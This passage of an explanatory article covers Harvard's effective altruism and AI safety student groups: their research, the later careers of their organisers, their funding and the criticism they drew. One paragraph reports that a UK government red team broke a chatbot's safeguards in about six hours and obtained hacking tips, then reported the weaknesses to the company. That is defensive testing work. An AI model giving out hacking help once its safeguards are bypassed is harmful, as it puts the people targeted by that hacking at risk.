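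The clearest evidence of research is AISST's (2024) count of over 24 papers and policy works that members had released since 1 June 2024, many with undergraduates in leading or substantial roles. One undergraduate, Rowan Wang, contributed to a method that trains a language model to cut off its own harmful output when its internal activity shows signs of harm. Another, Carson Ezell, was a first author of a paper arguing that outside auditors can't properly judge an AI system if they see only its inputs and outputs.

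The total is somewhat inflated because it includes three papers by a postdoc on machine learning for MRI scans and another on fairer image search, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Several of the most productive members were doctoral students or postdocs who already knew how to do research. AISST acknowledged that many members "come to AISST equipped to contribute".

In April 2025 the group held a joint workshop with MAIA, where members of CAIAC, another student AI safety group, heard speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluation organisation METR. That summer it ran an eight-week technical course and a seven-week policy course, which it advertised in *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*. In September a handout from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) described AISST as a community of technical, law and policy students, a broader membership than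 the aspiring alignment researchers of 2022. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* recommends AISST's courses near the top of a list for law students.

Applications for the spring 2026 technical course closed on 4 February. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, applicants should already know the basics of machine learning, and the group has in the past received over a hundred applications each semester and accepted around half. Those figures may be old, since the page's list of past rounds ends at autumn 2023. According to AISST's membership form, full members get a weekly meeting, frequent talks by researchers and professors, and access to the office at any hour.

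### Did the team grow out of HCEA?

The team grew out of the circle of people around HCEA. Pollack had been organising for effective altruism at Harvard, and the founders said the team would not have happened without her, Levin and Nikola Jurkovic. Levin was a co-president of the university-wide group and directed governance programmes for both HAIST and MAIA. Jurkovic became HCEA's president and by 2024 was also AISST's deputy director. The founders did not say which group ran the term of outreach before the team began, but they had been handing out *The Precipice*, and HCEA taught a course on that book.

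Scott and Wall-Feng, however, state that HAIST "is not an EA organization", but add that many HCEA members worked with it and that national EA funders supported it. AISST's *Our Mission*, the group's statement of purpose, explains the dangers of AI at some length and never mentions effective altruism. This omission is weak evidence about the group's origins, because the founders had decided from the start to emphasize the research over the philosophy when recruiting. Davies's account of his own motives is better evidence. He traced the idea to his machine learning research, so the team had at least one origin outside HCEA.

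Most likely, effective altruism organisers supplied the first recruits and much of the help, and Davies and Pollack used them to build an independent group. It is fair to call the team an offshoot of HCEA because the two shared people, as long as this doesn't suggest that HCEA planned or ran it.

### Where the organisers went

Ben Kuhn took the least direct route into AI of HCEA's early leaders. After Harvard he worked as a data scientist and engineer at a small financial technology firm, according to the interview *Ben Kuhn on the effective altruist movement*. By 2025 he was at Anthropic, where he says he spent his most productive weeks coordinating large, urgent engineering efforts. Whether that counts as AI safety work depends on what one thinks of Anthropic. The company does a lot of safety research, but it also builds some of the most powerful AI systems, and people who fear a race between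 developers may think that running its projects well makes things worse.

Ales Flidr planned as a student to research existential risk, but has mostly worked outside AI safety. He spent time on science communications at the AI company DeepMind, then led a biosecurity programme for two years, working on early warning of pandemics and on ultraviolet light that suppresses transmission. Pandemics are a standard concern among people who worry about existential risk, so he did not leave the subject entirely. He now manages a science accelerator, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Aleš Flídr*.

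Stephen Casper, who rebuilt the Arete Fellowship in 2018, has the clearest career in AI safety of the three. By 2023 he was a graduate student at MIT and a member of HAIST. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were the lead writers of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report connected with an international scientific meeting on AI safety in May 2026. Casper gave Harvard as his affiliation.

Levin, from the university-wide group, co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports AI safety research and teaching at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere. He now works at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, mainly on US public policy for advanced AI.

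Davies, one of the safety team's organisers, leads the red teaming group at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that his team needed about six hours to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get hacking tips from it. The team reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies, which try to fix them. Davies chose this job over one at a technology company in San Francisco.

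Sam Marks organised the large introductory course of autumn 2022 while finishing a doctorate in pure mathematics. He received the degree in May 2023 and moved to Northeastern University to work on interpretability. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which studies honesty in AI systems and how to audit them for misalignment, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*.

Naomi Bashkansky ran HAIST's weekly socials in 2022 and was its director of technical programmes by 2024. CTech's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy* reports that she then spent about 18 months working on safety and alignment at OpenAI. She resigned on 23 July 2026 and the next day joined Conduit, a startup that wants to turn brain signals into text without surgery. In Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text*, she says she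 liked a future in which AI "directly empowers humans rather than replacing us". She evidently sees a connection between her new work and her earlier concerns, but most people in the field would not call it alignment research.

### Would they have gone anyway?

These seven careers can't show that the Harvard groups caused anything. The seven were organisers, who were the keenest participants, and hundreds of others took the courses. Organisers with public jobs in AI are also easier to trace than people who went into medicine or teaching, so any list like this one will overrepresent successes.

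The admission rule is a bigger problem, because HAIST at first took only students who were already considering a career in alignment. A fair number of them would probably have gone into alignment even if the Monday dinners had no effect. Some of the organisers were already heading towards AI safety before the team could have influenced them. Davies founded it because he was already worried, and Marks appears from his MATS profile to have been in that research training programme's summer 2022 cohort, just before he taught the Harvard course. Kuhn worked in finance between Harvard and Anthropic, and AI companies grew enormously in the meantime.

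One good anecdote supports the other side. Wu told Harvard Magazine that he once confessed to Bashkansky that he expected to drift into academia. She replied that he was one of the few people with the power to make a difference, and that it was his duty to use it even if academia would be more comfortable. Wu went on to direct the group and planned a career in AI safety. He was already spending his time with people who cared about the subject, but the conversation probably had some effect, since he remembered it well enough to repeat it to a reporter.

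If AISST accepts about half of its applicants, it could learn more from its own records by comparing how many of those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed are working on AI safety five years later. Comparing everyone it accepted with everyone it rejected would be much less useful, because the organisers presumably pick the people who already look most likely to go into AI safety.

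## Who paid for the work, and what do its critics say?

HCEA began with small sums. Kuhn and Sturm raised thousands of dollars for speakers' fees and applied to Harvard for grants. One supporter promised back-up money in case the grants fell through, so that the organisers could guarantee speakers their travel costs. The organisers never needed that money. The anonymous donor who matched their first fundraiser gave to the charities, not to the club.

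By 2023 most of the group's money came from larger effective altruism organisations, according to Scott and Wall-Feng. They named Open Philanthropy, whose funds come mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Another funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund, had stopped taking applications from effective altruism groups at universities and was referring their organisers to Open Philanthropy, among others.

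### Grants to organisers and to the safety team

In February 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $75,000 for Fiona Pollack to organise the effective altruism community at Harvard. Pollack later told Scott and Wall-Feng that about $14,000 of the grant had gone to the Harvard AI Safety Team, with the funder's approval. The team spent $7,200 on software and most of the rest on accommodation at a workshop in Virginia with the MIT group.

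That autumn Open Philanthropy also recommended $3.1 million for 116 student organisers, an average of about $27,000 each. Three were at Harvard, including Xander Davies, who described his grant as "an hourly wage" and had quit other jobs to build up the safety team. By April 2024 the programme's total was about $5.9 million, according to Open Philanthropy.

The safety team soon had larger grants of its own. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for CEA to rent and refurbish a temporary office for the team for one year. The grant dates from August 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office*, a copy of the funder's listing. Later money went through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which Levin co-founded. Open Philanthropy recommended $151,678 for the team's office space and then $550,000 for AI safety teaching and outreach to Harvard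 students. It also recommended $387,741 for outreach that included the student groups at Harvard and MIT. In October 2024 those two groups got $1,170,000 for running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Student AI Safety Groups*.

From 2022 onwards, the largest grants were for AI safety. These five grants total about $2.5 million, some of which went to MIT's group. Pollack's $75,000 is the only comparable grant specifically for effective altruism at Harvard. HCEA also received smaller, hard-to-trace sums for events, but they are unlikely to close the gap.

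### The office in Harvard Square

The largest grant was for an office that neither student group would have run. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $8,875,000 for CEA to lease and refurbish a space in Harvard Square for five years, according to Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. About 50 people from effective altruism organisations and related projects would work there, so the grant came to about $35,000 per person per year. Ahmid and Michel, who managed the project, planned to open the office in the first half of 2023, with a separate area for outreach to students. They thanked Levin and Nikola Jurkovic, among others, for volunteering on the project.

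Scott and Wall-Feng wrote in 2023 that the office "never materialized". Levin told them that Open Philanthropy had put the grant under review after CEA signed the lease, and that CEA was trying to sublet the space to get the money back.

That account is incomplete, because Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Harvard Square Coworking Space* lists a second grant for the same project, of $7,644,020, awarded in April 2023. Open Philanthropy explains elsewhere that the recipient was the same organisation under a new name. The second grant probably replaced the first after the review, since both were for a five-year lease and refurbishment of the same office, but Open Philanthropy says only that it "follows" the earlier support. If it was additional, the total was $16.5 million.

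The renovation also seems to have been finished. *Effective Ventures Harvard Square Renovation*, a page by the architects Corgan, describes a 14,382-square-foot office across three historic buildings, with a café, a podcast studio and a meditation room. Corgan doesn't name anyone who worked there. Effective Ventures later decided to spin off all its projects and close, so it probably did not keep the office for the full five years. It is unclear whether the office opened as planned, or who took over the lease.

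### Was it worth the money?

In 2022 part of an Open Philanthropy grant paid for a weekend at Essex Woods, a retreat site an hour north of Harvard that charges about $5,000 a night. The organisers asked people on a feedback form how uncomfortable the spending had made them. Jōsh Mysoré, who had taken the Arete course that autumn and was thinking of leading a section, said of the money spent on space, food and socials, "What is effective about that?"

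Levin answered that some problems need people more than money, and that AI safety is an extreme case because so few people work on it. A company in that position spends money on recruitment. He thought several people had joined the movement because of a retreat, and that this was "absolutely something that we would have paid this money for".

His own figures allow a rough check. Two nights at $5,000 each cost $10,000. If 5–10% of the about 32 people at Harvard EA's spring retreat made a major change of plan, as he had guessed, each change cost roughly $3,000 to $6,000. This assumes that he and the Crimson's reporters were describing the same weekend, which is likely, since both mention a hot tub and Hamming circles. The estimate excludes transport, any extra charges and the organisers' time.

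Whether $6,000 is a lot depends on what a changed plan is worth. O'Keefe relied on a figure from effective altruism organisations that valued a junior recruit at $250,000. If that figure is right, the retreat paid for itself even if only one in 40 of the changed plans led to a junior hire who would not have come along otherwise. But organisations with plenty of money will put a high price on staff, and a person who doubts that their work does much good has no reason to accept their figure. The same $10,000 would have bought malaria medicine for about 1,400 children, at the $7 per child that Scott and Wall-Feng attribute to GiveWell.

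Daniela Shuman, one of the Arete chairs, argued that if $1,000 could get five able people to do AI safety research instead of other AI research, that would be "a pretty good use of money". It would be at $200 per person, but the retreat probably cost at least fifteen times that, and someone newly interested in existential risk is still far from a research career.

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in August 2022. Bergal and Zabel, who announced its organiser grants, had surveyed people working on the projects the two valued most. Of the credit respondents gave to sources connected with the movement for putting them on their current path, 6–7% went to effective altruism groups. Student groups got two-thirds to three-quarters of that, or about 4–5% of the total. This share is modest, and people are poor judges of what led them to their careers, but student groups cost much less than a $250,000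 hire.

Bergal and Zabel also argued that paying $35 an hour instead of $20 would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of getting a very strong group rather than a median one by five percentage points. The raise would cost $4,500 a year for an organiser who works 300 hours, so each extra strong group would cost $90,000 a year. They admitted they weren't sure that higher pay would have this effect and called it an experiment. They also recognised that good pay might attract people who didn't share their goals, and that the spending might look frivolous. They thought an AI safety group would have less trouble with appearances, because people associate the field with well-paid technology jobs and such a group doesn't claim to have found the best use of money.

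An effective altruism group does make that claim, or something close to it, which is why the retreat attracted criticism that a law firm's recruiting weekend would not. When people were suggesting names for the Harvard Square office, Levin advised against including "EA", partly because a nice central office would invite charges of hypocrisy. He thought such charges came from people who hadn't considered how much good offices help productivity. That may be true of some critics, but leaving "EA" out of the name doesn't answer the others.

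### A broad course and a narrower group

Newcomers to Arete read about global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Zazie Huml, one of HCEA's four board members in 2023, said that when they joined, the group itself had "no major initiative" in global health and only a couple of people involved in animal welfare. "It was only focused on longtermism and AI," Huml recalled. Huml at first concluded that this was not their community.

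Jurkovic, then the president, replied that the group tried not to favour any problem unfairly and gave people tools to judge for themselves. He added that students could work on other causes elsewhere, such as with Harvard College Animal Advocates. Huml's later experience is a better defence of the group. Someone in the group told Huml that resources would be available if they took the initiative, and Huml went on to lead several health projects, including a study of the sources of lead exposure in poorer countries. Huml still did not fully share the group's values, but appreciated its money and its access to experts.

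So the group was open to other causes, but it had a programme that students who cared about AI could join, while those who cared about malaria had to build their own. Funding probably contributed to this imbalance. Bergal and Zabel said they were happy to support groups focused on present-day problems, but the money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for longtermist work. A principled argument for the imbalance is that recruiting students helps AI safety more than it helps the fight against malaria, because a donor can pay people outside the movement to hand out nets, whereas AI safety needs people who will work out for themselves what to do. This might justify how a funder spends its money, but it doesn't justify giving students the impression that the group is open-minded about causes if most of its organisers have already decided which ones matter most.

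### Elite students, mostly men

Shuman thought outreach worked especially well in Cambridge because Harvard and MIT "have done the vast majority of vetting" for ambitious people. Ahmid and Michel made a similar case for the office, saying it would be near two of the world's top five universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has since concentrated on such universities. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* describes a vision of thoughtful student groups "at every top university" and extra support for their organisers from 2024 to 2026.

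If a few people do most of the good, and admissions offices are decent at finding able people, it makes sense to start recruiting at top universities. But admissions officers select for grades and ambition, and a movement that wants to do good also needs judgement and some altruism. The returns also fall as more organisers work at the same few universities. Jurkovic made this point himself in December 2022, when he suggested that students who wanted to build effective altruism communities might "consider not going to Harvard", since people there were already doing it well. Bergal and Zabel had found large differences in success even among top universities and thought the quality of the organisers could explain much of the variation, which counts against relying on a famous name. Their programme paid organisers in more than a hundred places, including Hanoi and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe.

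The group also attracted more men than women. Will Nickols, the other Arete chair, said that both the fellows and the applicants tended to be male, and Shuman said she was the only "she/her" leading a section. HCEA kept no demographic records, so the size of the imbalance is unknown. Shuman and Jurkovic both linked it to the gender imbalance in science and technology. Nickols suggested another cause, which the organisers could have done something about. He said most applicants heard about the course by word of mouth, and men tend to tell their male friends.

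Scott and Wall-Feng mentioned this alongside a March 2023 *Time* investigation in which seven women described sexual harassment, coercion or assault in effective altruism circles, particularly around San Francisco. Scott and Wall-Feng reported no such allegation about the Harvard group. Jurkovic told them the organisers were upset by the accounts and had spent time thinking about how to make the group more welcoming to women and people of colour.

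### The criticism from Columbia

The most detailed criticism of university groups came in 2023 from a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism group. The student had taken Columbia's version of Arete and, within three months of getting involved, was flown to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Almost everyone at the retreat said that AI safety was the most important problem. The student came home convinced and got approval for saying so, but realised months later that the approval had mattered more to them than the arguments.

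The former president thought retreats have this effect because newcomers are in an unfamiliar place among confident people, with no time to look up the counterarguments. The course adds to the problem because students who like the weeks on existential risk and AI find a community waiting for them, while the others drift away, so the next set of organisers is more uniform than the last. The former president admitted contributing to this. At the end of one Arete section, two of five students named AI safety as the most pressing problem, though neither had any background in AI. The former president urged those two to apply for conferences and advanced courses but did not follow up with the other three.

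In the post, the former president also called their own pay as an organiser "outrageous", said it had not made them take the job more seriously, and proposed paying only students who needed the money or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

It is unclear how much of the critique applies to Harvard, because the former president said they knew Columbia well but other selective universities only through conversations with organisers. Harvard did have the same course, paid organisers and retreats, and Huml's first impression fits the account of who stays. The critique also helped change Levin's mind about retreats. Harold Klapper, who had taken a fellowship at Harvard, complained that in a movement "you kind of have to buy into the whole thing".

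There is also some evidence against the criticism. Scott and Wall-Feng sat in on an Arete meeting about global health and saw nobody lecture. The fellows questioned the readings, one fellow preferred the charity that GiveWell listed fourth, and the discussion leaders left several questions open. But Nickols had suggested that session to them, and it was in the second week, before the topics criticized in the Columbia post. A visit to the week on AI would have been a better test. The Harvard retreat in spring 2022, with its hikes and board games, also seems milder than the one in California.

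The former president conceded that people who become deeply involved may mostly have held similar views beforehand. If so, the groups harm people's reasoning less than the post suggests, and they also deserve less credit for the careers that follow.

One reader who had worked on intensive rationality workshops said they used the same kind of atmosphere to make people receptive, but taught only methods of thinking and never argued for a particular cause. Another thought AI safety should become its own movement so that effective altruism could go back to asking an open question. At Harvard, the safety team had already been separate for more than a year. The split allowed HCEA to broaden its focus, but according to Huml, the group was slow to do so.

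### Changes in funding since 2024

Soon afterwards, from 1 January 2025, Open Philanthropy stopped paying stipends to undergraduate organisers and referred effective altruism groups to CEA for money. Graduate students who ran other kinds of groups could still get stipends, partly because, Open Philanthropy explained, paying them for their time is "less unconventional". One of the Columbia complaints had been that paying undergraduates to run a club was odd. But Open Philanthropy's opinion of student groups had not changed. It called the decision difficult, said the stipends had provided real value, and went on paying for retreats, food and some offices.

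Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its university programme altogether on 22 July 2025, according to its *University Group Funding*. AI safety groups now apply to Kairos, an organisation that supports student organisers. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to hand over its small grants programmes where it could and thought Kairos had a strong team. Kairos offers money and mentoring in one programme, and hopes that, as a smaller organisation, it can respond better to what organisers need.

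Coefficient Giving still accepts applications from organisations that run student programmes and have full-time staff. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative seems to qualify, so Harvard's safety team may be able to keep receiving the same donors' money through it, while HCEA has to ask CEA for funding.
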